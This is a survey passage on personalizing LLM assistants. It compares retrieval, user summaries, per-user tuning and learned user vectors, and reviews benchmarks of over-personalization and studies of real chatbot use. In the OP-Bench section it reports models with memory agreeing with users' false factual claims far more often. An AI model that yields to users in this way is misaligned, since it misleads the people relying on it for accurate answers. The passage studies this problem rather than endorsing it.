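Choosing a retriever for each request helped more than training one. For each request, the system generates one output with each of BM25, recency, Contriever and the two trained retrievers, plus one with no profile. Another trained model then picks one of the six outputs. This was the first method to beat the non-personalized baseline on tweets, though some of its gain may come from having six drafts to choose from. A version that needs less computation because it picks the retriever before generating any text scored 0.190 on headlines, compared with 0.203 for the full version.

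### Writing a summary of the user

A language model can summarize the history in advance, and the summary then goes into the prompt with each request. If the summary includes the user's preference for fixed routines, that preference is available when they mention cooking, whatever topic it came from.

This solves the yoga problem only if the summarizing model identified the trait and the whole summary fits in the prompt. O-Mem, for example, retrieves traits from its list by their similarity to the request, so it could still leave out the one about routines.

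The O-Mem paper tested these written traits on 50 requests for research reports, based on conversations with 25 real users. An LLM judge scored how well each report matched what the user wanted. The average score was 44.5 with the traits and 42.1 without them, and using the traits reduced the retrieved text from 28,600 characters to about 6,500. With only 50 requests, the difference in scores could easily be due to chance, but the reduction in text is large. In PersonaMem-v2, a small model trained to keep its own summary also scored higher than one trained to read the whole history.

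### Adjusting weights for each user

OPPU, a 2024 method by Tan and colleagues, fine-tunes for each user without storing a separate full model for everyone. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each large matrix $W$ of the model's weights, or parameters, alone and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The service stores one large model for everyone and a small set of corrections for each person.

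Salemi and Zamani compared retrieval with this kind of per-user tuning in 2024, and Liu and colleagues reproduce their test scores, shown in the table above. Tuning barely changed the results. It added 0.4 points on citation choice, where Contriever added 13.4. Tuning beat Contriever only on tweets, where it matched the model without a profile.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data each person provides. Even a hundred abstracts, a long record for one person, are a tiny training set. The citation task is also difficult because the profile lists the user's own papers but none of their earlier choices between two references. Salemi and Zamani's method only resembles OPPU, which tunes a Llama model, so the result doesn't show how OPPU would have scored.

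Tuning for LaMP also took 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors and 18 terabytes of storage, according to figures Liu and colleagues take from the same comparison. They report about 100 hours and 150 gigabytes for their own method.

### Compressing the history into one vector

That method, PPlug, gives the language model a vector computed from the user's entire history. A small encoder turns each past item into a vector $h_i$ and the request into a vector $x$. Items closer to the request get more weight, and the weighted items are added up:

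$$w_i = \frac{e^{x \cdot h_i}}{\sum_k e^{x \cdot h_k}}, \qquad P = \sum_i w_i\, g(h_i).$$

The function $g$ is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model takes as input. The model receives $P$ just before the request, as if it were one more token. Training on data from all users adjusts the request encoder, $g$ and a shared instruction vector, while the language model stays fixed.

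PPlug had the best score on all six tasks. But its instruction vector and other trained parts can also learn patterns that apply to all users, while the no-profile model in the table was not trained on LaMP. On tweets, for example, PPlug can learn how to turn ChatGPT's tidy wording back into something that looks like a tweet. On the user split, FlanT5-base trained without profiles did better on tweets than the much larger FlanT5-XXL with no LaMP training. Much of PPlug's gain on tweets could therefore have little to do with the individual user.

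When Liu and colleagues removed the instruction vector, their method still beat the others. They take this as evidence that the user vector provides most of the benefit. However, the parts that compute the user vector are also trained on all users' data. A better control would give the trained system another user's history.

Their other experiments do suggest the whole history is useful. When they built the vector from only the four items closest to the request, scores fell on all six tasks, with film-tag accuracy dropping from 0.565 to 0.492 on the validation set. A person's other film tags may show which words they like to use, even when the films have little in common. Adding the text of one retrieved item to the full vector improved scores on five of the six tasks, with film tags again the exception, so the vector doesn't capture everything a relevant example provides.

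PPlug needs access to the model's input vectors, which companies that sell models through an ordinary text interface don't usually allow. A user also can't read the vector to see what it contains. Liu and colleagues argue that the vector protects privacy because users could compute it themselves without sharing their documents. But they also cite the 2023 paper *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* as evidence that encoders preserve a document's information, so the vector may still reveal some of what the documents say. Combining many documents should make any one of them harder to recover, but Liu and colleagues don't test this.

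### Is it enough to read everything?

Models with long context windows can now read histories that once would not have fit, which removes one reason for retrieval. But GPT-5.5 did better with some form of memory than with the full history on PersonaMem-v3's questions about changes, and so did the small Qwen model in *MemOnce*.

Selecting context can help for reasons besides saving space. The agent in *Leto* did far better on PrefEval with selected context, even though the whole conversation had only ten turns of filler. Selection seems to have worked partly by reminding the agent that the preference mattered.

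A strong model may not need retrieval to find the relevant parts of a conversation. With only a reminder, o1-preview followed nearly every restaurant preference in PrefEval even after 300 turns, while Zhao and colleagues report 38% for Claude 3 Sonnet with retrieval on the same topic. The gap reflects the models as well as the methods. On PersonaMem, GPT-5-mini reading the full history also scored higher than any of the five memory systems did with GPT-4.1. The questions appear to be the same, but the models and the scoring differ.

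None of these results compares plain message retrieval with the full history on a leading model of late 2026. Even if reading the full history proved more accurate, it would cost more. Unless the service can reuse earlier processing, a 100,000-token history requires processing about 40 times as many input tokens per request as the 2,600 that raw retrieval used on LoCoMo.

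## When a profile should not be used

PrefEval's queries and PersonaMem's questions are all designed to depend on what the model knows about the user. Neither benchmark includes requests for which the best reply ignores the profile, so neither can measure how often a model over-personalizes by using information about the user where it is inappropriate or unhelpful.

### A perfect score for always personalizing

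As a hypothetical example, suppose a user sends an assistant 1,000 requests, and the user's profile matters to the answer in 100 of them. The other 900 are ordinary requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet or explaining a tax form. Suppose also that using the profile in an ordinary reply makes the reply worse 60% of the time.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests need the profile, and using it spoils 60% of the replies to the other 900. A model that always uses the profile handles all 100 correctly and scores 100% on a benchmark made only of such requests, but in deployment it also spoils $0.6 \times 900 = 540$ replies. A model that never uses the profile scores zero on that benchmark but fails on only 100 of the 1,000 requests.

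More generally, let $p$ be the share of requests that need the profile and $h$ the share of the others that it makes worse. Always applying the profile causes more failures than never applying it whenever

$$(1-p)\,h > p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad h > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If one request in ten needs the profile, $h$ only has to exceed 11%.

### Preferences in formal letters: BenchPreS

In *BenchPreS*, the model writes on the user's behalf to recipients such as a loan officer, a tax agent or an admissions committee, where some of the user's preferences clearly don't belong. The benchmark has ten invented users and 39 recipient-task pairs, all formal. Each user's stored memory has about 152 entries, five of which are preferences about how the assistant should write: a role, a format, a tone, habits such as emojis, and a nickname.

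Three of the researchers independently judged whether each preference suited each letter, and kept only the cases where all three agreed. On average, 3.3 of the five preferences did not suit a letter. For example, bold type might be fine in a letter to a tax agent, but jokes would not be.

Let $g = 1$ if a preference should be applied and 0 if it should not. An LLM judge sets $\hat{z} = 1$ if the preference shows up in the letter and 0 otherwise. The misapplication rate (MR) and the appropriate application rate (AAR) are then

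$$\text{MR} = \frac{\sum \mathbf{1}[g = 0 \wedge \hat{z} = 1]}{\sum \mathbf{1}[g = 0]}, \qquad \text{AAR} = \frac{\sum \mathbf{1}[g = 1 \wedge \hat{z} = 1]}{\sum \mathbf{1}[g = 1]},$$

where the sums run over all users, letters and preferences, 1,950 combinations in total. A model that always applies everything gets 100% on both, and a model that ignores the preferences gets 0% on both. The ideal is an MR of 0% and an AAR of 100%.

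The table shows the results for the four largest models, first with an ordinary memory prompt and then with an added instruction to use suitable preferences and suppress the rest.

| Model | MR | AAR | MR, told to be selective | AAR, told to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
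| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's letters contained an average of nearly three preferences that should have been left out. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", and a letter to an insurance agent ended with the signature "Rambo". Having the preferences in memory also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's average score for completing the task from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 5, but hardly changed GPT-5.2's.

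*BenchPreS* concludes that models which follow preferences more strongly also over-apply them. The comparison between models is weak evidence for this. The correlation between AAR and MR is about 0.49 across all ten models, but it drops to 0.07 without Mistral 7B, a small model that applied few preferences, whether appropriate or not. The four models in the table have almost the same AAR but very different MRs. Better evidence is that turning on step-by-step reasoning raised both rates in two model families.

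The added instruction to be selective worked much like PrefEval's reminder, but in the opposite direction. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication by 74 points and its appropriate application by less than four. So Gemini could evidently tell that jokes are inappropriate for a loan officer, but didn't act on this without the instruction. The instruction helped DeepSeek much less.

These are also easy cases. The researchers left out recipients such as a former partner, where people might reasonably disagree about the right tone. Most people would immediately know not to write to a lawyer in the format of a school newsletter, so a low MR here wouldn't show that a model can handle subtler cases.

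### Histories with no obvious link to the request: VIBE-Bench

A profile can also be hard to use because it has no obvious connection to the request. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng et al., 2026) tests cases where only psychological theory connects the profile to the request. It has 3,504 invented people, each with a history of two to four chats about their work and leisure. The test set covers 128 of them.

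In the first task, the user describes something distressing and the model must offer support. The chats contain signs of the user's Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Research links these traits to ways of managing emotions, such as looking at an event in a different light. GPT-5-mini wrote each target reply around a strategy that suited both the event and the user's main trait. In the second task, the model judges whether the user's job fits their interests, using a theory that sorts both into six types. Half of the test users have a matching job.

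The table gives average accuracy over six models. For the first task, accuracy means that the reply used the intended strategy.

| What the model had | Emotional support | Job and interests |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Full history | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Written summary of the history | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| Passages retrieved by BM25 | 21.5% | 55.5% |
| Passages retrieved by similarity of meaning | 22.7% | 55.7% |
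| Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data | 18.0% | 84.0% |

Giving the models the full history made them three points worse at choosing a strategy. With only 128 test cases, that drop could be chance, but none of the methods helped much. The history did help with the second task, which requires knowing the user's job and interests.

To find the source of the errors, Jiang and colleagues added a sentence to the history stating which strategy the user preferred. Two fine-tuned models then got every case right. When the history instead named the user's trait, and the models only had to match it to a strategy, they scored 57% and 68%. So most of the difficulty was in matching traits to strategies.

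An assistant probably shouldn't make this connection at all. The answer key treats a tendency found across many people as one person's preference, so it may mark a strategy wrong even when the user is happy with it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the links are weak evidence and should never override what a user says, and they warn that relying on them could lead to stereotyping. The benchmark also has no cases where the model should ignore the profile. A low score on the first task therefore shows that a model didn't guess the strategy from the user's personality, but not that it gave poor support.

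### The smallest profile that is enough

Instead of leaving the choice to the model that writes the reply, a separate program can decide how much of the profile to put in the prompt. *Less Is Personal* defines the goal as the cheapest profile that does almost as well as the best one. Let $U(S)$ be the benefit of putting the ordered set of records $S$ in the prompt, compared with using no records, and let $c(S)$ be its cost in tokens. If $U^*$ is the highest benefit available, the program should choose

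$$S^{\text{min}} \in \arg\min_S\, c(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(S) \ge U^* - \epsilon.$$

Suppose that for one request a single past headline gives a benefit of 0.50, three give 0.52 and ten give 0.47. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, one headline is enough because its benefit is within 0.03 of the best. For another request, the best possible selection gives only 0.02. The empty profile has a benefit of 0 by definition, which is also within 0.03 of the best, and it is the smallest selection, so the program should use no history.

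Finding the exact answer would mean trying every ordered selection of records, so ENOUGH learns to approximate it. During training, it tries many selections and scores each by how much more likely it makes the user's real answer, with extra credit for records that help more than similar records from other people and a penalty for length. A small controller learns to predict these scores. For a new request, Contriever finds up to 20 candidate records. The controller starts from an empty profile and at each step either adds a record or stops. The language model then writes one reply.

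With Qwen3.5-9B generating the outputs, ENOUGH beat the strongest of eight other methods on all six public LaMP tasks, by 0.5 to 1.8 points on the five scored by accuracy or ROUGE-1. ENOUGH used an average of 510 tokens of history, compared with 931 for plain retrieval of five records. It made 15.0% of outputs worse than they would have been with no profile, compared with 23.2% for plain retrieval.

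The controller chose the empty profile for between 8% and 30% of requests, depending on the group of cases. It did so most often when comparable records from other people were hard to find, and for users with short histories. In a separate check, the researchers forced it to continue after it had decided to stop. One more record improved the combined measure of benefit and cost in 18.0% of cases and lowered output quality in 16.9%. Three more records improved the combined measure in 9.9% of cases and lowered quality in 35.9%. The controller stopped too early in 8.8% of cases and too late in 10.7%.

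All of these requests come from LaMP, whose tasks are designed on the assumption that the user's history should help. An ordinary assistant also gets requests for things like spreadsheet formulas, so an empty profile might be the right choice more often. A headline also counts as "worse" here if it shares one word fewer with the published one, even if no reader would mind. And ENOUGH needs the user's real answers for training, which an assistant giving advice doesn't have.

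### With and without a profile: UXBench Pro

In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared seven assistants' replies to 1,000 requests, with and without a short description of the user. The requests were based on the logs of a widely used Chinese assistant. Each description was written from a coarse profile of the user's age group, type of region, schooling, role in life, phone price, how much they use AI, and how they tend to rate replies. One example is a well-educated adult in a major city who tends to be critical.

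The judge was a reward model. The researchers trained it on cases where users asked the assistant for a second reply, assuming that the second was better. They checked it on 800 pairs of replies for which the user's choice was logged. It agreed with the user in 77% of cases without the profile and 82% with it, compared with 83% for human annotators.

When the request opened a conversation, the judge preferred the reply written with the profile at a rate of 0.502, which is about chance. The rate fell to 0.412 when there was earlier dialogue. It was 0.427 after one earlier turn and 0.396 after four or more. Hong and colleagues suggest that the dialogue already shows much of what the profile would add. This seems plausible, but later requests may also differ from opening ones in other ways.

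Shorter replies may explain part of the loss. Six of the seven assistants systematically wrote less when they had the profile, and the more an assistant shortened its replies, the less often the judge preferred them ($r = 0.96$). GPT-5.5, the exception, was also the only assistant whose replies benefited from the profile in every group of users. A correlation over seven assistants can't show that length was the cause. The judge might favour long replies, or the assistants might have cut useful content. Still, shortening the replies surprisingly didn't help, even though verbosity was one of the most common faults in the originals.

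The result also depends on whether the judge is given the user's profile. The judge preferred the personalized reply in 37.5% of comparisons without the profile and in 45.2% with the user's true profile. Using a scrambled profile instead removed 57% of that increase, so more than half of the increase came from matching the reply to the right user. The rest seems to have come from showing the judge any profile at all.

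Results also varied with how users gave feedback. The reward model predicted that users who gave frequent, mixed feedback would prefer the personalized reply in 62.8% of comparisons, and critical users in 61.3%, but users who almost never gave feedback in only 39.5%. This last group and the users who gave occasional feedback made up about two-thirds of the sample, which pulled the average down. None of these predictions was checked with the users, who never saw the new replies.

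### What people choose for themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants extracted past queries and a profile from their own ChatGPT accounts and added recent events from their lives. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered the queries with and without relevant memories, and the participants chose the reply they would rather receive. The table shows how their choices varied with the instructions about using memories.

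| Instruction | Preferred memories | Preferred no memories | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Only the last row shows a large gap. The study also used the 15 pairs per person in which memories changed the reply most, so the figures don't describe a typical request. When ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same reply in only 68% of cases.

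The averages don't show how much results differed between models. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude's and GPT's replies with memories by about 10 points, but preferred Gemini's without them by 29 points. An earlier Gemini model also had the highest misapplication rate in *BenchPreS*, so this problem may be common across Gemini models.

Automatic judges chose replies with memories much more often than people did. Among pairs with a clear preference, people chose the reply with memories 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 when it was given the memories and 81% for a standard reward model. A developer who relied on either judge would conclude that memories improved these replies, although people more often preferred the replies without them. People also tended to prefer the reply with memories when it was longer, which is another reason to control for length in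 comparisons like UXBench Pro's.

### A fair test needs both kinds of request

Ignoring the profile can also do harm. A user who has told an assistant about a seafood allergy should not have to mention it again before asking for a restaurant, and PrefEval showed that many models fail to act on such statements. The two kinds of failure may also not be equally harmful. In the example of 1,000 requests, suppose that missing a real need does ten times as much harm as unwanted personalization. Never using the profile would then do $100 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ units of harm, compared with 540 for always using it, so always using it would become the better policy.

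A test made only of requests that don't need the profile would be just as easy to beat. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions to test for three kinds of over-personalization: bringing up irrelevant facts about the user, agreeing with the user when they are wrong, and giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false factual claims fell from 81 to 39 out of 100 when it had retrieved memories.

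But a model with no memory gets the best score on this test. Hu and colleagues therefore also ran the memory systems on LoCoMo, which tests recall from long conversations. The table shows both scores for GPT-4o-mini, where higher is better.

| Memory | Avoiding over-personalization | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | – |
| Plain retrieval | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 56.8 |
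| MEMOS | 41.9 | 77.9 |

MEMOS recalled far more than plain retrieval but also over-personalized more. Mem0 recalled less than plain retrieval and still over-personalized more, so over-personalization isn't simply a result of good memory.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of request in one test. Each of its 953 items pairs a request with a stored preference, and the model must label whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer, or decide it. For instance, a user who likes music with a strong beat probably doesn't want it when asking for something to fall asleep to. The table gives the share of correct labels.

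| | Ignore | Support | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

GPT-4.1 would look almost as good as people on a test with only the last kind of item, but across all three kinds it scored 53% and people scored 95%. The prompt told the models to consider whether each preference applied, so a general reminder wasn't enough in this case. Feng and colleagues also found that the models' written replies rarely ignored a relevant preference and often used an irrelevant one. PrefEval found the reverse, probably because its preferences appear thousands of tokens before the request instead of right next to it.

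Free-text versions of such a test also need a judge that can tell the two errors apart, and current judges often mistake too little personalization for improper use. Changing how memories appear in the prompt can partly remedy over-personalization. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grouped memories by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Across seven models, the best version reduced the use of memories from unrelated areas by an average of 8.8% without making the replies less useful.

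## Whether the tasks resemble real use of assistants

The harm from over-personalization depends on how many requests need the profile. Benchmarks can't measure this because their designers choose the requests. Studies of real conversations don't measure it either, but they show what people ask about, which is a useful check on the benchmark tasks.

### What people ask for

The best-known study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI and Harvard. They used an automatic classifier on a sample of ChatGPT conversations, 1.5 million according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Nearly 80% were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. A United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, gives the shares as about 29%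 for guidance and 24% each for information and writing. It also notes that people use ChatGPT more for editing than for drafting.

A newer university study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), found almost the same mix. It collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, while work and coursework each made up about a fifth overall. The participants do paid online micro-work and many are students, so office workers would probably use ChatGPT more for work.

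The mix of tasks also depends on the product. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures, in which computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) leaves out Codex, the company's coding agent, so ChatGPT figures probably understate how much technical work people give to AI. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, where the main uses were learning, advice, content generation and information retrieval.

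### The four suites beside real use

The table compares these uses with the tasks in the four main suites. The first column of figures comes from the 2025 study, except for the multimedia share, which is from OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026). The second comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella.

| Use | ChatGPT overall | Four countries | LaMP and LongLaMP | PrefEval | PersonaMem |
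|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring | 29% | 28.8% | Not tested | Mostly recommendations | Recommendations and advice |
| Seeking information | 24% | 22.0% | Not tested | Some product choices | Some product choices |
| Writing and editing | 24% | 21.5% | Eight writing tasks | Not tested | Only in version 2 |
| Technical help | Small | 8.5% | Not tested | Not tested | Only as filler |
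| Images and other media | 7.8% of messages in 2026 | – | Not tested | Not tested | Only in version 2 |
| Predicting the user's own choice or rating | No category | No category | Three LaMP tasks | Not tested | Not tested |
| Recounting how the user's tastes changed | No category | No category | Not tested | Not tested | Two of seven question types |

LaMP and LongLaMP cover a common use, writing, but with kinds of text that few people need, such as headlines and scientific abstracts. The work conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected were often about CVs, job applications, professional emails and social media posts. LongLaMP's email task is close to one of these, professional emails. Neither benchmark has a task in which a model improves a draft while keeping the writer's voice, although editing is a large part of real use.

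PrefEval and PersonaMem cover the largest category of use, but they concentrate on recommendations. Tutoring alone makes up about 10% of ChatGPT messages, and a good tutor has to know what the student already understands. That is a different kind of personal information from a preference, such as disliking jazz.

The benchmarks mostly lack factual questions, and LaMP-QA excludes them by design. Yet looking up specific facts is the most common of the 24 topics in OpenAI's classification, according to *ChatGPT really does offer mundane utility*, a blog post about the 2025 study.

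The three LaMP tasks in which the model chooses from given options least resemble what people want from an assistant. Salemi and colleagues doubted how realistic citation choice and rating prediction are. A researcher might ask an assistant to find papers to cite, but would be unlikely to ask which of two papers they are more likely to cite themselves. A shopper who has just written a review already knows how many stars to give. These tasks can still show whether a model finds a pattern in a user's history, because they have exact correct answers.

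Models did much better on PersonaMem's unusual question types than on recommendations. People ask for recommendations far more often, so an average weighted by real use would probably be lower than the published one.

### People often explain themselves as they ask

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also classified conversations by what the user was doing. "Expressing" conversations, in which users share emotions, statements or reflections rather than ask for information or a task, grew to roughly a fifth of the total in each country. The growth wasn't only due to new kinds of users joining, because among 449 people with long histories, the share rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three.

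One of the researchers read 400 of these conversations and found hardly any in which people only expressed emotion. People described their situation and then asked for something. One Nigerian user, for example, had paid an online seller a large sum, heard nothing back and wanted to know what to do. Such descriptions let the assistant give a specific answer.

PrefEval places the important fact thousands of tokens away from the request, and LaMP-QA hides the forum poster's own explanation. Both designs make it possible to measure what a history adds, but they remove context that many users would give with the question. UXBench Pro's results for later turns in a conversation suggest that a profile may add much less when the user has just explained the problem.

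Some requests depend on what the user said on another day, but the usage studies don't count them. To count them, researchers would have to determine, for each message, whether that history would change the best answer.

The suites also miss much of the variety in users' languages. In India, 31% of expressive conversations were not in English, compared with 11% of those in which the user wanted a task done. In Pakistan, translation between Urdu and English was the largest group of conversations, at 7.2%. LaMP is entirely in English, so it can't test whether a model recognizes a preference mentioned in Urdu and applies it to a request in English.

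### Real people without an assistant, and an assistant without real people

The histories in LaMP and LongLaMP contain people's real habits and contradictions, but they aren't conversations with an assistant. PrefEval and PersonaMem do use such conversations, though a language model determined what the user would say and how clearly.

Donated chat histories vary widely in length, and their conversations are probably much shorter than PersonaMem's simulated ones. The median participant in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study had 60 conversations, the same number as in PersonaMem's longest histories, but a quarter had 15 or fewer and another quarter had at least 193. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of histories that users obtained under European data protection law, reports about 138,000 conversations with 825,000 turns, an average of about six each, compared with 15 to 30 in PersonaMem's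 sessions. The studies may count turns differently, but the gap is large. A real history is more likely to consist of many brief exchanges, each with little evidence about the person.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* found that most of its participants had disclosed personal data by mid-2025, and that the kinds of data they disclosed became more varied over time. Realistic histories therefore exist, but the personal data in them makes them hard to publish.

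A simulated user can make the task too easy because the designers start with a list of preferences and then write conversations to express them. Every preference therefore leaves evidence in the conversations, unless the designers deliberately omit that evidence, as RealPref sometimes does. Simulated users also tend to be consistent, whereas a real user may do things that don't reflect a lasting preference, such as ordering salad all week because a colleague chooses the restaurant, or buying a toy for a nephew.

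### Simulated behaviour anchored in real logs: LUNAR

In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how far simulated behaviour drifts from real behaviour. Their benchmark uses logs of everyday app activity covering clothing, food, housing and mobility. The published logs are synthetic, but the designers based them on anonymized records from a large commercial platform. A language model expands a real demographic record into a profile, plans the person's weeks, days and parts of days, then writes individual records. At each planning and writing step, the model is given real logs to imitate, which the designers later remove.

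They compared the results with real data using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$. If $A = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ is their average, then

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{A(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{A(x)}.$$

Identical distributions score 0. Two sets of real logs also differ somewhat, so the designers report that figure as a reference point.

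| What they compared | Real and real | Real and anchored simulation | Real and unanchored simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of behaviour | 0.037 | 0.105 | 0.330 |
| Time of behaviour | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

Without real logs to imitate, the language model placed activities at fairly plausible times but was far off on how much people did. The amounts it generated diverged from real data about nine times as much as real samples differed from each other, and nearly three times as much even when it had real logs to imitate. An assistant that treats frequent behaviour as a sign of a strong preference could infer the wrong preferences from such data.

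LUNAR's logs also came closer to real behaviour than those of two other synthetic datasets, DynamicMem and Mem-PAL. The real logs in that comparison likely came from the same platform as the anchors, which would have given LUNAR an advantage. These measures describe whole populations, so a dataset could match them well and still contain individuals whose records make no sense. However, an LLM judge rated the plausibility of LUNAR's logs at 4.67 out of 5.

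The benchmark has 300 requests modelled on real ones and 150 users, each with about 950 records covering 12 weeks of behaviour. For each request, a language model wrote a generic answer, identified personal information that would improve it, and then found or created records that supply this information. As a result, the log always contains something useful for the request, which is often not true of real logs.

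GPT-5.1 compared each personalized answer with a generic one and gave it two scores from 1 to 5, one for covering the user's needs and one for turning the evidence into advice. The table gives the average of the two scores for four of the 19 models.

| Model | Whole log | Relevant records only | Retrieved records | Facts stored by Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.83 | 4.07 | 3.15 | 2.97 |
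| Gemini Flash | 3.90 | 4.02 | 3.13 | 2.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.24 | 3.66 | 2.74 | 2.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.42 | 3.12 | 2.40 | 2.20 |

The stronger models did much better with the whole log than with retrieved records. This may be partly because 188 of the requests need records from more than one area of life, and a search for text similar to the request can easily miss those records. On these requests, Kimi-K2.6 scored 4.14 when it received relevant records from all the areas it needed and 3.11 when it received records from only one. Models still scored an average of 0.21 points higher with retrieved original records than with Mem0's extracted facts.

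A separate judgment covered privacy, including whether an answer cited exact times and places or drew conclusions about the user's personality. Gemini Flash, which had the highest score when given the whole log, was one of four models that personalized well but exposed too much about the user. Kimi-K2.6 did nearly as well and was not among the four. The main score does not reflect this difference, which users might well care about.

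### Real social media timelines: SocialPersona

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *SocialPersona* from actual social media records. They started with 8,000 accounts, filtered out celebrities, businesses and accounts with few images, and ended up with 171 people. Each timeline has up to 200 posts from two years, with images and dates. The answer key contains 2,597 interests in seven areas, such as food, gaming and pets. It separates stable interests from recent ones, which show up mainly in the last 90 days.

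Two Gemini models proposed the interests, and five trained annotators spent about 350 hours checking them against the posts. The annotators removed 8% of the proposed interests, reworded 3% and added only 1%. People checking a list are less likely to notice what is missing from it, so the answer key may leave out interests that the models missed.

The first task is to list a user's interests from the timeline. Six models were tested on it with a subset of 100 users and captions in place of the images. GPT-5.4 usually recognized the areas a person cared about, with an F1 score of 0.84. But only 23% of the specific interests in the answer key appeared in its lists, and 60% of the specific interests it named were right. Across all six models, the lists averaged 1.5 interests per area, compared with 3.4 in the key. Removing an instruction to prefer broader labels hardly changed the results.

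Recent interests were much harder to identify than stable ones. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.34 for stable interests and 0.07 for recent ones. Some models classified nearly every interest as stable, even though they had the dates. Summarizing the timeline in blocks of 20 posts raised GPT-5.4's F1 on recent interests to only 0.12. A model that has this much trouble telling new interests from old ones would struggle with the changes that PersonaMem tests, where the user usually gives the reason.

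In the second task, the model answers a request for a recommendation. GPT-5.5 graded the replies on a scale from 0 to 5. Given the raw timeline, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 for fluency but only 2.4 for covering the user's interests. Letting it write a profile first raised the coverage score to 2.5. Other models scored lower with this step when their profiles contained too little detail.

SocialPersona uses real people's behaviour, but the researchers wrote the requests and the account holders never saw the replies. The researchers also excluded health, politics and other sensitive subjects, which protects the users but removes some of the most common reasons for seeking personal advice. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, health and wellness was the largest group of conversations in both India and Brazil. SocialPersona also requires each user to have at least three areas of interest. This excludes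 people who reveal little, and with them an assistant would most need to detect that it has too little information.

### When the assistant has to do something

People increasingly use assistants to book, order and search on their behalf, so assistants need to complete tasks as well as give good answers. *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 tasks, such as booking a restaurant or arranging a trip, across 20 areas. Its 1,500 user profiles combine real people's demographic details with preferences and summaries of past interactions that a language model generated. Claude 3 Sonnet plays the user in a conversation with the assistant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the result.

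The seven assistants, all from 2023 and 2024, completed 89% to 96% of the tasks in a single area but scored only 1.9 to 2.3 out of 4 for personalization. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence of substantial room for improvement. However, in these main results, the assistants were told to personalize but weren't given the user's profile. They could get information about the user only through the conversation, so the low scores don't show that they failed to use information they had.

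A further test added parts of the profile for Claude 3 Sonnet.

| What the assistant had | Tasks completed | Personalization, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 96.0% | 2.13 |
| Demographic details | 95.5% | 2.16 |
| Summaries of past interactions | 96.8% | 2.59 |
| Current situation, such as time and place | 95.7% | 2.20 |
| All three | 96.3% | 2.57 |

Past interactions helped with personalization but hardly affected whether the assistant finished the task. Demographic details added almost nothing, even though a language model had generated the preferences to match them. This is reassuring because, if those details had helped, a model could have scored well by stereotyping. On tasks spanning several areas, the summaries raised completion from 77.5% to 81.3%.

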